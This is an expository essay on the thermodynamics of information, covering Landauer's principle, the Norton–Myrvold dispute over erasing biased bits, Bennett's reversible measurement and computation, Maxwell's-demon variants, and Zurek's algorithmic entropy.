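Norton (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, denies that the probabilities assigned to a stored bit have any thermodynamic significance. A molecule free to roam a cylinder spends half its time in each half, and Norton calls this kind of probability dynamic. A stored bit stays where it is, so giving it a probability of one half only expresses uncertainty about its value. Norton calls this kind static. Norton argues that −k Σ p ln p is a thermodynamic entropy only if the probabilities are dynamic, and that Landauer mistakenly used static ones as if they had the same meaning.

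Norton calculates the cost of erasure from phase-space volumes instead. Let V₀ and V₁ be the volumes that correspond to a stored ZERO and a stored ONE, including the surroundings. One procedure has to take both to the same reset state. By Liouville's theorem the volumes can't shrink, so the reset state needs a volume of at least V₀ + V₁. A state of volume V has entropy k ln V, so erasing a ZERO raises the entropy by at least k ln[(V₀ + V₁)/V₀], and likewise for a ONE. If the two values occur with probabilities p₀ and p₁, the mean increase is

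S_reset − p₀S₀ − p₁S₁ ≥ −k [p₀ ln(V₀/(V₀ + V₁)) + p₁ ln(V₁/(V₀ + V₁))]

The fractions on the right are the dynamic probabilities, the shares of time the particle would spend in each well if there were no barrier. Norton points out that the right-hand side equals the bit's Shannon entropy only if p₀ and p₁ match these fractions. If the wells have equal volumes, the right-hand side is k ln 2 whatever the values of p₀ and p₁. Norton adds that nobody has offered a procedure that gives off less heat for a biased bit.

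If w₀ and w₁ stand for the two fractions, the right-hand side becomes

−k Σ p ln w = −k Σ p ln p + k Σ p ln(p/w)

This is the Shannon entropy plus a mismatch term, the same formula as for a reset that assumes the wrong odds, with w in place of q. For a 90:10 bit in equal wells, it gives 0.325k + 0.368k = 0.693k. So Norton's formula agrees with Kolchinsky and Wolpert's result for a procedure that lets the particle spread over two equal wells. Norton's formula counts against Landauer's principle only if no procedure can change the fractions before the particle starts to spread.

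### A procedure that fits the odds

Myrvold's procedure does change the fractions, which are 0.9 and 0.1 by the time the operator removes the partition. Norton's formula applied at that moment gives 0.325k. Norton (2025) had already examined this procedure in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* and agreed that its mean heat is kT times the Shannon entropy, but rejected it on two grounds.

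One objection is that this isn't a single procedure. A molecule on the left pushes the partition along and a molecule on the right resists it, so Norton argues that the operator needs different apparatus for each. This seems to be a problem with pistons more than with erasure. In the double well, the operator can first raise the less likely well by kT ln 9, or about 2.2 kT, while the barrier is still up, and then carry out the four steps. The electric field follows the same schedule whichever well holds the particle, and the mean heats are again 0.105 kT and 2.303 kT. Norton left open whether a more elaborate procedure could work for both starting positions without a change of apparatus.

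The other reason is that the heat depends on the old value, so the surroundings keep a trace of it. Norton calls erasure "strong" if it leaves the surroundings in the same state whatever the bit was, and "weak" if the final state of the surroundings may depend on the bit. For strong erasure, Norton's minimum is k ln 2 of entropy for either value, however likely each value was.

Myrvold's bound gives the same answer. His proof assumes that the bath starts in thermal equilibrium, uncorrelated with the memory, and that the operator varies the forces on a schedule that doesn't depend on the memory's state. The laws of mechanics then conserve the value of −k Σ p ln p for memory and bath together, and Myrvold uses this to show that the mean heat given off is at least T times the fall in that quantity for the memory alone. Let D₀ and D₁ be the mean heats from resetting a ZERO and a ONE, in identical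 wells. These depend on the procedure, and not on how often each value occurs or what anyone believes about it. Since the same procedure would also reset any mixture of the two,

pD₀ + (1 − p)D₁ ≥ −kT [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

for every p between 0 and 1. That is equivalent to

exp(−D₀/kT) + exp(−D₁/kT) ≤ 1

in which p no longer appears. This is the condition Szilard found for measurement, but Myrvold derives it for erasure from mechanics and an equilibrium bath, without assuming the second law. If D₀ and D₁ have to be equal, each must be at least kT ln 2, which is Norton's result for strong erasure. If they can differ, one can be small as long as the other is large enough.

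Norton and Myrvold therefore agree that strong erasure gives off at least kT ln 2, setting aside thermal fluctuations, which Norton regards as a much larger source of entropy. They differ over weak erasure. Norton finds no minimum for it, because the surroundings can take over the whole difference between a ZERO and a ONE. For example, someone could turn a cylinder by ninety degrees, so that a molecule on the left or right ends up at the top or bottom. If the molecule's height counts as part of the surroundings, the bit has left the memory without giving off any heat. Norton grants that the interesting case is a different one, where the only trace of the bit is a slight difference in how much the surroundings heat up. In Myrvold's proof, the memory exchanges heat only with a bath in equilibrium, and the mean heat given off must still be at least kT times the Shannon entropy.

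Norton's claim that erasing a biased bit gives off as much heat as erasing a random one holds only if erasure must leave no trace at all. With the procedure built for 90:10 odds, the bath's final energy differs by 2.2 kT depending on the bit's original value. The energy of a bath of a billion gas molecules is uncertain by tens of thousands of kT, so nobody could recover the bit from that difference. The machine that raises the well may keep a clearer trace, because raising an occupied well takes work and raising an empty one takes none. If something stores a record of that work, the bit has only been moved, but Myrvold's bound still holds because it concerns only the memory and the bath and allows for records elsewhere.

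Norton used to disagree more with Myrvold about strong erasure. In *Eaters of the lotus* (2005), Norton attributed the heat to an irreversible expansion, which happens in the double well when the barrier is lowered, and objected that nobody had shown the expansion to be necessary. Jordan and Manikandan replied that an operator can avoid it only by moving the particle according to where it is, which requires holding a record of the bit. Norton answered that they were speculating about all possible devices from how computers happen to work. The 2025 paper, however, derives the k ln 2 minimum for any strong erasure.

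Bennett gives an example of the expansion occurring in a device that wasn't designed to produce it. The philosopher Orly Shenker proposed a gear that returns a sliding key to a neutral position with the same turn, whether the key starts on the left or the right. Bennett points out that the key must have some play between the teeth. Where the two paths merge, the range over which the key can rattle suddenly doubles, and the gear then has to squeeze that range back down.

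### Where was the entropy before?

Bennett and Norton both expect resetting a random bit to release kT ln 2 of heat, but they still disagree about where the entropy comes from. Bennett holds that the bit contains k ln 2 of entropy, which the procedure moves to the bath. Norton holds that the bit contains none, because the particle is definitely in one well or the other, and that the procedure creates k ln 2 when it lowers the barrier.

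Norton argues that the usual derivation of the formula −k Σ p ln p from heat and temperature fixes it only up to an additive constant. Lowering the barrier between two wells lets a particle confined to one of them expand irreversibly into both, which should raise the entropy. A particle in an unknown well should therefore have less entropy than one that wanders over both. Norton chooses the constant so that the entropy of an unknown bit is the average of the entropies of ZERO and ONE.

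This choice implies that raising the barrier on a wandering particle lowers the entropy by k ln 2, with no increase anywhere else. Norton accepts that inserting Szilard's partition reduces entropy, contrary to the second law of ordinary thermodynamics. In a related example from Myrvold, a molecule starts in the left half of a cylinder, and an operator takes out the partition, waits, and puts it back. The molecule is now in one half or the other, with as much room as before, so the volume of its state hasn't changed. But the operator has lost the chance to get kT ln 2 of work from knowing where it was. Myrvold concludes that volume is the wrong measure of dissipation when the outcome is a matter of chance.

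He doesn't insist on calling the odds of a stored bit an entropy, since the system behaves the same either way. One can reserve the word "entropy" for properties of the physical state, or use it to keep track of how much work someone can get with the knowledge and tools they have. In the second usage, uncertainty about how a tossed coin has landed, for example, adds thermodynamic entropy only if knowing the answer would let someone get more work out of the coin, or get it more reliably.

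The minimum can also be defined without reference to anyone's uncertainty. *Universal Work Extraction from Individual Sequences by Finite-State Information Engines* (2026) deals with a fixed tape of symbols that has no probabilities attached. A device with the tape's contents built in can reset it without doing any work, but a machine with a limited number of internal states can't hold a copy of an endless tape. For such machines, the minimum work per symbol is kT times the tape's block entropy, which measures how varied its successive stretches are. For an endless tape with nine ONEs to every ZERO and no other pattern, the minimum is 0.325 kT per bit.

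## Can a measurement be made without producing entropy?

Bennett (1982) argued in *The Thermodynamics of Computation* that a measurement need not produce entropy. It can in principle be thermodynamically reversible, as long as the memory is blank beforehand. Even with such measurements, a demon that has to reset its memory after every cycle gains nothing, because Szilard's engine yields at most kT ln 2 of work per cycle and resetting a random bit gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat.

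In *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding* (1994), Landauer agreed that the unavoidable loss comes from resetting the measuring device, before its first use and after each use. He called the long acceptance of Brillouin's view "one of the great puzzles in the sociology of science". Describing a measurement method that uses up energy gives no reason to think that it is the best method.

### The engine's cycle in phase space

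Bennett drew the engine's cycle as a series of phase-space diagrams. The molecule's position runs along the horizontal axis and the state of the demon's memory along the vertical one. The memory has a blank state, S, and two others, L and R, for a molecule found on the left or on the right. Bub, in *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation*, divides the diagram into six equal cells, one for each combination of a half of the cylinder with a state of the memory. At each stage, the possible states of the engine and memory fill some of these cells:

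1. The molecule wanders through the whole cylinder and the memory is at S. The possible states fill two cells, left-S and right-S.
2. The demon inserts the partition. The molecule is now stuck in one half, but it could be either half, so the same two cells are full.
3. The demon measures. If the molecule is on the left the memory goes from S to L, and if it is on the right the memory goes from S to R. The possible states now fill left-L and right-R.
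4. The demon slides a piston in from the empty side, removes the partition, and lets the molecule push the piston back out. The molecule can now be in either half whatever the record is, so the possible states fill four cells.
5. The demon resets the memory to S, and the possible states fill only left-S and right-S again.

Counting the cells gives the entropy at each stage:

| Stage | Cells filled | Entropy of molecule and memory | Change in the bath's entropy since the start |
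|---|---|---|---|
| Before the measurement | 2 | 1 bit | 0 |
| After the measurement | 2 | 1 bit | 0 |
| After the expansion | 4 | 2 bits | −1 bit |
| After the reset | 2 | 1 bit | 0 |

The measurement moves the occupied region of phase space to different cells without changing its volume, so nothing elsewhere has to expand to compensate. The volume shrinks only at the reset. The volume of the surroundings must then at least double, by Liouville's theorem, so the demon must turn kT ln 2 of work back into heat. No step in this ideal cycle creates entropy. The expansion moves one bit of entropy out of the bath, and the reset moves one bit back.

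### Copying onto a blank register

Because the memory starts blank, the measurement is one-to-one and can leave the volume unchanged. To copy a value x into a register y in this way, Bennett writes y := y + x, which means "replace y with y + x". If y starts at 0, it ends up equal to x, and y := y − x undoes the operation.

With single bits, where 1 + 1 counts as 0, the operation affects the pair (x,y) like this:

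(0,0) → (0,0)
(1,0) → (1,1)
(0,1) → (0,1)
(1,1) → (1,0)

Each starting pair leads to a different result, so the operation is logically reversible. But y ends up as a copy of x only if y started at 0. To get a copy whatever y held, a machine has to perform y := x instead, which takes both (0,0) and (0,1) to (0,0), erasing y's old value.

Bub, following the physicist Richard Feynman, argues from this that copying requires no work. The argument uses two tapes that carry the same message. Each tape is a row of boxes, and each box holds one molecule, on the left for 0 or on the right for 1. An operator goes along the first tape and, wherever it has a 1, traps the molecule in the matching box of the second tape and turns that box over. The second tape now holds only 0s, and the operator has done no work. Resetting two identical tapes therefore takes no more work than resetting one, so making the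 copy can't have required any work either. Bub concludes that the same is true of measurement, since it only establishes a correlation.

This argument assumes that the operator can respond to each box of the first tape without producing entropy, which is much of what Szilard and Brillouin's followers would dispute. It shows that copying without producing entropy is consistent, but not that any physical process can do it. Bennett described a device to show that one can.

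### A magnet that copies a bit

Bennett's memory element is a magnet so small that all of it is magnetised in the same direction. It is longer than it is wide, and its magnetisation settles along the long axis, pointing down for 0 or up for 1. This is another double well, with the direction of magnetisation in place of a particle's position. A sideways magnetic field lowers the barrier between the wells. When the field is just strong enough to remove the barrier, the magnet is "soft", and a very weak field along its long axis can tip the magnetisation either way.

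The device has a fixed reference magnet at the top, which always holds 0, and a fixed data magnet at the bottom, which holds the bit to copy. Between them is a region with a strong sideways field. A soft, movable magnet starts next to the reference magnet and also holds 0. The operator slowly moves it down into the sideways field, where its two energy wells merge into one, and on towards the data magnet. By the time it reaches the lower edge of the field, the reference magnet is too far away to have any effect. The data magnet's weak field tips the movable magnet to match, and the barrier between the two wells returns as the movable magnet leaves the sideways field.

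The reference magnet makes the start of the copying process reversible. Its weak field favours 0 while the barrier disappears, so the magnetisation shifts smoothly from the 0 well into the single well. The standard reset procedure has no such field, so it creates k ln 2 of entropy when the bit is known. The copying device avoids creating this entropy only because the movable magnet is known to hold 0 at the start.

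The forces on the magnet in the second half of its journey are equal and opposite to those in the first half, so the work they do cancels out. What remains is a drag, which arises because the magnetisation takes time to adjust to the changing fields. The drag is proportional to the magnet's speed. If it is γ times the speed, and the magnet travels a distance d in time t, the energy lost is

γ × (d/t) × d = γd²/t

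Taking ten times as long cuts the loss to a tenth, and a slow enough process makes it as small as desired. Running the process in reverse erases one of two bits known to be identical, again with almost no loss.

To measure the molecule in Szilard's engine, the demon lets the molecule tip the magnet instead. Bennett supposes that the molecule is diamagnetic, so it weakly opposes any magnetic field. If the molecule is in the right half of the engine, it distorts the sideways field just enough to tip the soft magnet upwards. The demon then slowly turns off the field, and the record remains. Earman and Norton object that thermal fluctuations would ruin a device like this, and Kastner objects that Bennett gives the demon unrestricted access to the molecule's properties. These objections concern what physical devices can do and don't show an error in the counting of states.

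### Writing over an old record

Suppose the demon doesn't reset its memory, but writes each result over the last one. The old record is unrelated to where the molecule is now, so before the measurement the molecule and memory together have 2 bits of entropy. Afterwards the memory matches the molecule, and together they have only 1. The other bit must go into the surroundings, so the measurement gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat. Bennett accepts that this kind of measurement is irreversible, but he attributes the heat to the loss of the old record rather than the gain of the new one.

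One way to check this is to vary the old record and the molecule's position separately. In each of these cases the demon makes its memory match the molecule, whatever the memory held before:

| Memory beforehand | Molecule beforehand | Information gained | Entropy that must go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Equally likely in either half | 1 bit | 0 |
| Random old record | Equally likely in either half | 1 bit | 1 bit |
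| Random old record | Certainly on the left | 0 | 1 bit |
| Already matches the molecule | Equally likely in either half | 0 | 0 |

The demon can learn a bit without giving off any heat. It gives off heat, kT ln 2 for one bit, when it destroys a record that it could not have worked out from what remains, even if it learns nothing in the process.

Bennett insists on this because people who attribute the entropy to measurement tend to conclude that every transfer of information must dissipate about kT ln 2 of energy per bit. His counterexample is RNA polymerase, an enzyme in cells that copies a gene by building a strand of RNA, adding whichever of the four nucleotides matches the next place on the DNA. The reaction can run in either direction, and Bennett writes that in the right conditions, which are not those of a living cell, it could dissipate less than kT per nucleotide.

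The efficient way to get rid of the RNA would be to run the copying backwards, checking each nucleotide against the DNA before removing it. Cells instead use other enzymes, which break up RNA without this check. If such an enzyme runs backwards, it is about equally likely to add any of the four nucleotides, only one of which is correct. Keeping it running forwards therefore takes four times the phosphate concentration that a checking enzyme would need, which wastes kT ln 4, or about 1.4 kT, per nucleotide. This equals Landauer's minimum for erasing two random bits, the amount of information that one of four equally likely nucleotides can store. The waste is small compared with the roughly 20 kT per nucleotide that the cell has already used to make the RNA quickly and accurately.

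### A demon that seems never to erase

Earman and Norton thought that a better program might let the demon avoid erasure. Their demon has a memory with only two states, L and R, and L also serves as the blank state. It runs as follows:

1. Insert the partition. The memory is at L.
2. Find the molecule. If it is on the left, leave the memory at L. If it is on the right, switch the memory to R.
3. If the memory is at L, run program-L. If it is at R, run program-R.
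4. Program-L: attach pulleys so that the left chamber can expand, collect kT ln 2 of work, remove the pulleys and go back to step 1.
5. Program-R: attach pulleys so that the right chamber can expand, collect kT ln 2 of work, remove the pulleys, switch the memory from R to L and go back to step 1.

None of these steps looks like an erasure. Program-R runs only when the memory is at R, so its last switch takes the memory from one known state to another. Landauer had written in 1961 that a procedure designed for such a switch could presumably do it without increasing entropy. Yet the gas and the memory end each cycle as they began it, and kT ln 2 of heat has become work. Earman and Norton argued that if the demon never erases anything, Landauer's principle can't be what stops it.

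Bennett replied in 2003 that program-L and program-R are each logically reversible, but that the whole program is not. The demon can return to step 1 from the end of either one, and its logical state then no longer shows which one it ran. This merging of two paths loses a bit just as erasure does, so the demon must expend the work it gained when the paths merge.

This is more than a redefinition of erasure, because the record still exists just after program-R has switched the memory back to L. The memory no longer holds it, but the demon is at the end of program-R rather than program-L, so its place in the program still shows where the molecule was. A computer keeps its place in a program in a physical register, and any machine that can follow two different routines needs an equivalent. The final switch in program-R uses this second copy of the record to clear the first, just as y := y −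 x clears y when y equals x. Going back to step 1 then clears the second copy, with no other copy left to compare it to.

Norton (2005) was not persuaded. He asked what counts as a computational path, and why merging two of them should produce entropy. Suppose the demon's memory is a molecule held between two pistons. To switch it from L to R, the demon slowly moves both pistons across, and the work spent pushing one is recovered from the other. The space available to the molecule stays the same throughout. Unlike in the usual erasure procedure, the molecule never spreads over both positions, so it doesn't have to be compressed back into one.

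That is true of the molecule, but something has to move the pistons at the end of program-R and not at the end of program-L. Whatever does this must be in a different state in each case, and must be back in a single state when the next cycle starts. Norton also suggested that a device might keep track of its procedure using the state it is erasing, but that state changes during the procedure. Both versions also can't end with everything in exactly the same state, for the reason Landauer gave against a single frictionless reset.

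Norton correctly pointed out that mechanics only requires microstates of the whole system to stay distinct. The memory is only part of that system, so its two states can merge as long as the surroundings differ. But those differences take up phase-space volume, and this demon leaves no volume for them. Suppose the gas and memory start with volume v and the bath with volume Ω, for a total of vΩ. After a cycle, the gas and memory again have volume v, and the raised weight is in the same state whichever program ran. The bath has lost kT ln 2 of energy, so if it is still in equilibrium, its volume is only Ω/2. The total would then be vΩ/2, contrary to Liouville's theorem. The k ln 2 minimum that Norton derived in 2025 for strong erasure rests on a similar count, and it seems to apply to this demon too.

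So Bennett's reply defeats the program. Bub had defended Bennett differently and less convincingly. He argued that a demon whose reset depends on the memory's state is just an automatic switch, like Smoluchowski's trapdoor, and that such devices are known to fail. But Bennett's own demon is automatic too, and the trapdoor fails because of its thermal motion, which has no obvious connection with merging.

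### What merging looks like in a machine

The gear that Shenker (2000) proposed in *Logic and Entropy* is more useful here, although Shenker meant it to show that logical irreversibility has nothing to do with dissipation. Where the sliding key's two paths meet, its play (the room it has to move) doubles, and squeezing it back takes kT ln 2 of work. Bennett adds that making the teeth fit more tightly doesn't avoid this work, because the argument holds for any amount of play, and with no play the key's position would need an entropy of minus infinity. The doubling and squeezing are the expansion and compression that Norton could not find in the demon's program, and here they occur in a machine that only merges paths.

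Earman and Norton also described a demon that does erase its memory, but the erasure apparently dissipates less energy than the demon extracts as work. The demon runs three of Szilard's engines side by side and extracts work only if all three molecules are on the left, which happens one time in eight. Its memory normally stays at B. When all three are on the left, the demon sets the memory to A, collects 3kT ln 2 of work, and sets the memory back to B. Otherwise it leaves the memory alone and tries again. Earman and Norton assumed that each of the two changes to the memory dissipates kT ln 2, which leaves a net gain of kT ln 2 in one cycle out of eight.

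Suppose a demon runs three one-molecule engines only when it finds all three molecules on the left, which happens one time in eight. Its memory records that result as A and any other result as B, and is then reset to B. The heat from resetting must be counted even when the memory is already in B, because the same procedure has to work from either state. Under Myrvold's condition for erasure, such a procedure can give off no heat from B only if it gives off an infinite amount from A. The best procedure gives off an average of 0.377 kT per cycle, while the engines yield an average of only 3/8 × kT ln 2, or 0.260 kT. The demon loses the difference, 0.117 kT, because it also learns something when the molecules are not all on the left and makes no use of it.

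These replies do not answer the objection that Earman and Norton raise against both Brillouin's principle and Landauer's. Both programs fail if the demon and its surroundings obey Liouville's theorem and the bath starts in equilibrium. But those assumptions already rule out any cycle that turns the heat of a single bath into work, whether or not the machine has a memory to erase. Bennett grants that there is "some justice" in this, and says Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law. He still thinks it worth teaching, because it corrects the belief that measuring and copying inherently produce entropy, and because anyone who hears about the demon will want to know exactly why the demon fails.

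## Can the cost be avoided by never erasing, or by undoing a computation?

If a machine gives off heat only when it destroys information, it might avoid the heat by saving everything it would otherwise destroy. Landauer considered this in 1961 and thought it only postponed the problem, because the machine would have to erase the saved information before it could reuse the memory. *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (Bennett, 1973) showed that a computer can clear the saved information without erasing it, by running backwards. This works for anything the computer has worked out from its input, but generally not for the input itself, which for an agent that learns includes its measurements.

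### Compute, copy, retrace

Suppose a machine divides a whole number by four, halving it twice and dropping the remainder each time. Given 13, it gets 6 and then 3. Both steps are logically irreversible because different inputs can give the same result, and 12, 13, 14 and 15 all end up as 3. If the input is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 15, a machine that overwrites each number with the result of the next step destroys 2 bits and gives off at least 2kT ln 2 (about 1.39 kT) of heat.

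Bennett's machine has a work tape for the number, plus a history tape and an output tape that both start blank. It runs in three stages:

1. It halves the number twice and writes each dropped remainder on the history tape.
2. It copies the result onto the output tape.
3. It runs the first stage backwards, using each remainder to rebuild the number before it and blanking the history tape as it goes.

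| Step | Work tape | History tape | Output tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13 | blank | blank |
| First halving | 6 | 1 | blank |
| Second halving | 3 | 1, 0 | blank |
| Copy | 3 | 1, 0 | 3 |
| Undo second halving | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Undo first halving | 13 | blank | 3 |

The machine ends with only the input and the answer. It has destroyed no information, because running backwards used the two remainders to rebuild the 13. Without the second stage, which copies the answer onto blank tape, running backwards would also have removed the answer. This copying is already one-to-one, so it adds nothing to the history.

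Bennett proved that this works for any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape. If the original machine takes n steps and its output is l symbols long, the reversible one takes 4n + 4l + 5 steps and needs n + 1 squares of history tape. These steps are simpler than the original ones, so the computation takes only about twice as long. For example, a million-step computation with a 100-symbol output becomes 4,000,405 simpler steps and needs 1,000,001 squares of history tape.

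The history is the larger burden, but the machine can shorten it by dividing the job into segments. It clears the history after each segment and keeps only a snapshot of the work tape from the start of the segment. Once it has copied the final answer, it runs the whole series backwards to clear the snapshots too. This doubles the time again but cuts the temporary storage to about 2√(ns) squares, where s is the number of squares the original machine uses. If the million-step computation uses 100 squares, dividing it into a hundred segments cuts the temporary storage from a million squares to 20,000.

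The machine usually has to keep the input, because different inputs can give the same output. If the output determines the input, a machine with programs for both directions can clear the input as well. Bennett later added that a machine without the reverse program may have to find the input by trial and error, which can take exponentially longer. Bennett credits Lecerf with writing the first reversible program. Lecerf's work attracted little attention, perhaps because it treated reversibility as pure mathematics.

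Saving energy also requires hardware that can exploit a reversible program. In Bennett's "Brownian computer", thermal motion moves the parts back and forth along the path of the computation, and a weak force makes forward steps slightly more common. RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes, works this way. If its raw materials are 10 per cent above their equilibrium concentrations, it takes 11 steps forward for every 10 back and dissipates about 0.1 kT per net step.

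If its program is irreversible, such a machine can step backward into states it never passed through. In the halving example, a 3 could go back to 6 or 7, and a 7 to 14 or 15. If each state has m possible predecessors on average, the machine has to dissipate more than about kT ln m per step to avoid wandering among them. With two predecessors, this is kT ln 2, the same as Landauer's figure. With one, the dissipation can be made arbitrarily small by running the machine slowly enough, although Norton disputes that a Brownian computer is thermodynamically reversible.

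### Why a measurement is harder to undo

The machine can clear its history because it can turn everything in that history back into the input. A measurement record came from a system outside the memory, so the memory has to interact with that system again to clear the record this way. If x is the measured quantity, setting y to y − x clears the record y only if x still has the value that the memory recorded.

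Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) explain in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* that while the memory and the object are separated, neither one's entropy can fall, except for small fluctuations, and their mutual information can't grow. If the object changes at random or something overwrites the record, the mutual information falls and the total entropy rises.

In Szilard's engine, the demon can undo its measurement as long as the partition is in place. Once the partition is removed and the molecule has moved around the whole cylinder, the record is no longer correlated with the molecule's position, so it is a random bit that the demon can only erase.

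Sometimes the match between the record and the object is only partly lost. If there is a 10% chance that the object has switched to its other state, subtracting its present state from the record leaves 0 with 90% probability and 1 with 10% probability. Resetting this biased bit gives off at least 0.325 kT of heat, compared with 0.693 kT for an unbiased bit. Predictable change does not raise the minimum heat, at least in principle. An astronomer with an exact record of a planet's position and velocity last year could update it by a reversible calculation, then clear it by subtracting the planet's present position and velocity.

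In *Algorithmic randomness, physical entropy, measurements, and the Demon of Choice*, Zurek considers a demon that tries to undo only the measurements that yield little work. With a 90:10 partition in Szilard's engine, the molecule is in the small part one time in ten and yields 2.303 kT of work, far more than the 0.693 kT needed to erase a one-bit record. The other nine times it yields only 0.105 kT. If the demon could undo those nine measurements and start again without using any work, it would gain a net average of 0.161 kT per measurement, which would violate the second law.

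But the demon has to undo the measurement before it pulls out the partition. This leaves its memory blank, and the demon always measures when its memory is blank. The molecule is still in the large part, so the demon keeps measuring and undoing the measurement forever. If it pulls out the partition first, it avoids this loop but can no longer undo the measurement. An extra bit showing that it has already measured would itself be a record of the result.

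The demon can reduce the work needed for erasure by saving its results on a long tape and compressing them first. A random sequence with one success in ten compresses to 0.47 bits per result, and erasing those bits takes 0.325 kT of work per result. This equals the average work that the engine yields with this partition, so the demon gains no net work.

### What a tape is worth

A demon can also clear a record by cancelling it against a second copy instead of its source. Bennett uses four kinds of tape to show which records a machine can clear this way or by computation, and how much work each tape could provide.

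A tape of N zeros can do NkT ln 2 of work. If each zero is a molecule in the left half of a box, the molecules can push pistons as in Szilard's engine, and this leaves the tape random. The blank tape therefore acts as a fuel, although the energy comes from the surrounding heat bath and the tape supplies only low entropy.

The first N binary digits of pi look as random as coin tosses, and a simple apparatus that lets the molecules expand would extract no work from them. But a short program turns N zeros into these digits, and a reversible computer can run it backwards to recover the zeros. The pi tape can therefore yield as much work as the blank one.

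A tape of N coin tosses normally can't provide any net work. An apparatus with the tape's exact sequence built in could turn the tape into zeros, but only by cancelling the tape against its own copy. Without a copy, erasing the tape takes as much work as the resulting zeros could provide.

The machine can turn seven identical copies of a random tape into six blank tapes and one random tape by subtracting one copy from each of the other six, digit by digit, which leaves those six all zeros. It can't blank the last copy this way because it has no other copy left to subtract. If it then uses the six blank tapes as fuel, it ends up with seven different random tapes.

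### The length of the shortest program

Shannon's formula can't explain why the pi tape is worth more than the coin tosses, because it applies to probability distributions, not individual sequences. The algorithmic entropy of a sequence x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a standard computer print x and stop. A million digits of pi have a low algorithmic entropy, since a short program can produce them. A typical sequence of a million coin tosses has an algorithmic entropy of about a million bits, because no program for it is much shorter than the sequence. Bennett points out that few sequences can be compressed much, since there are only enough programs of N − 10 bits to describe at most one in 1,024 of the N-bit sequences.

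The choice of computer makes little physical difference. One computer can run another's programs using an interpreter, so their values of K differ by at most about the length of the interpreter. Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that even an absurdly long interpreter of 12 gibibytes would change a system's entropy by less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin.

Awkwardly, no program can calculate K for every sequence. Finding a short program shows that K is small, but no general method can show that it is large. Ebtekar and Hutter argue that any measure of entropy that obeys the second law must share this defect. Suppose a method could certify that sequences have more than a billion bits of entropy. A short program could use it to search for such a sequence, print it, and reversibly cancel an existing copy against the printout. The program could then run backwards to undo the search and the printing. The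 certified entropy would have fallen by a billion bits with no increase elsewhere.

### Ignorance plus the record

Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, used algorithmic entropy to describe a measurement from the demon's side. The demon has one definite result in its memory, and has to decide what to do with it. Averages over other results it might have obtained don't tell it how much work this one is worth. Zurek proposed that the physical entropy of the system, for that demon, is

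S = H + K

H is the Shannon entropy of what the demon still doesn't know about the system, and K is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the demon's data. A measurement reduces H but usually increases K.

Consider 1,000 boxes, each with a molecule that is equally likely to be on the left or the right. This table gives the approximate entropies in bits as the demon looks into them:

| Boxes examined | Ignorance H | Record K, typical result | Sum | Record K, if all are on the left | Sum |
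|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 10 | 610 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

If the molecules are all on the left, the demon only needs to record that fact and the number of boxes, which takes about 10 bits plus a small overhead. It can then let the molecules expand and keep nearly all of the work. If the result is typical, the demon gets the same work from the molecules but uses all of it to clear the record.

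At equilibrium the lucky cases are too rare to help. Suppose the possible results have probabilities p and records of length K bits. Zurek uses programs that mark their own end, so no program is the beginning of another. The lengths of such programs always satisfy

Σ 2^(−K) ≤ 1

If one bit of record counts as k ln 2 of entropy, this is Szilard's condition on measurement again, with a term for each possible result, but here it follows from the mathematics of codes. It implies that

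Σ pK ≥ −Σ p log₂ p

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the measurement reduces the demon's ignorance, so the record must be at least that long on average. Shannon showed that a suitable code needs at most one bit more. For a large system whose probabilities are simple to describe, as they are at equilibrium, the sum H + K therefore stays almost constant on average.

Zurek then showed that the net work from an engine is at most kT ln 2 times the increase in H + K. The increase in H provides the work, and reducing K uses some of it. This limit assumes that the demon has already compressed its record as far as possible. If it has the short program, it can compress the record reversibly by printing a second copy, cancelling the original against it, and running the program backwards. But there is no general method for finding the shortest program, so the demon may never find it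 and would then have to erase more bits.

Replacing data with a summary also takes energy, because bits have to be erased. Bennett, Gacs and colleagues (1993), in *Thermodynamics of computation and information distance*, considered a computer that turns x into y and keeps nothing else. It has to take in about as many bits as are needed to specify y given x, and erase about as many as are needed to specify x given y. Suppose an agent replaces temperature readings with their average. The readings determine the average, so the agent needs no new bits. If the readings take up 10,000 bits after compression and the average takes up 20, the agent has to erase about 9,980 bits.

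Ebtekar and Hutter object that Zurek's entropy depends on what someone has measured. They prefer to include the demon's memory in the physical system and define entropy as the length of the shortest description of the whole. Knowledge then counts only if it is physically stored. With this definition, the second law holds at every step, not just over a complete cycle.

Ebtekar and Hutter's version of the law allows small decreases in entropy, but a decrease of more than about 1,000 bits has a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Their version also assumes that when phase space is divided into small cells, a system's chance of moving to each cell depends only on the cell it is in now, not on earlier ones. They acknowledge that it is still an open problem which real systems behave this way.

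### An agent that never erases

An agent could keep every record. Zurek agrees that a demon with a large unused memory can turn heat into work until the memory is full. The demon doesn't break the second law, because it never completes a cycle. It uses its blank memory as a zero-entropy heat sink.

A demon running Szilard's engine with one-bit records would fill about 430 terabytes of blank memory to raise a one-gram weight by a millimetre. It would gain nothing by measuring, because it could have used the blank memory directly as fuel to do the same work. Even an enormous memory could not record everything. Garner and Vedral (2018), in *The ultimate physical limits to reversibility*, estimate that the whole visible universe could store the complete history of an object no more than about ten microns in radius.

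To continue beyond its first supply of blank memory without erasing anything, the agent has to find more low entropy outside. Ebtekar and Hutter describe an "information engine" that does this with a memory of 20 characters. It starts with 5 characters of waste and 15 zeros, then goes through these steps:

1. It swaps 12 of its zeros for 12 random characters in its surroundings, and copies its own "genome" into the cleared space.
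2. It swaps its 17 characters of waste for the string "YummyAlphabetSoup".
3. It compresses this string to 5 characters, which gives it 15 zeros again.

Every step is reversible, but the surroundings now contain 17 characters of incompressible waste in place of a compressible string. If the engine picks up strings that don't compress, its compression program may lengthen them and use up some of the remaining zeros. After too many such strings, the engine runs out of blank memory and "starves". In surroundings at equilibrium, almost every string is incompressible, so an agent there could learn only until it had used up the blank memory it started with.

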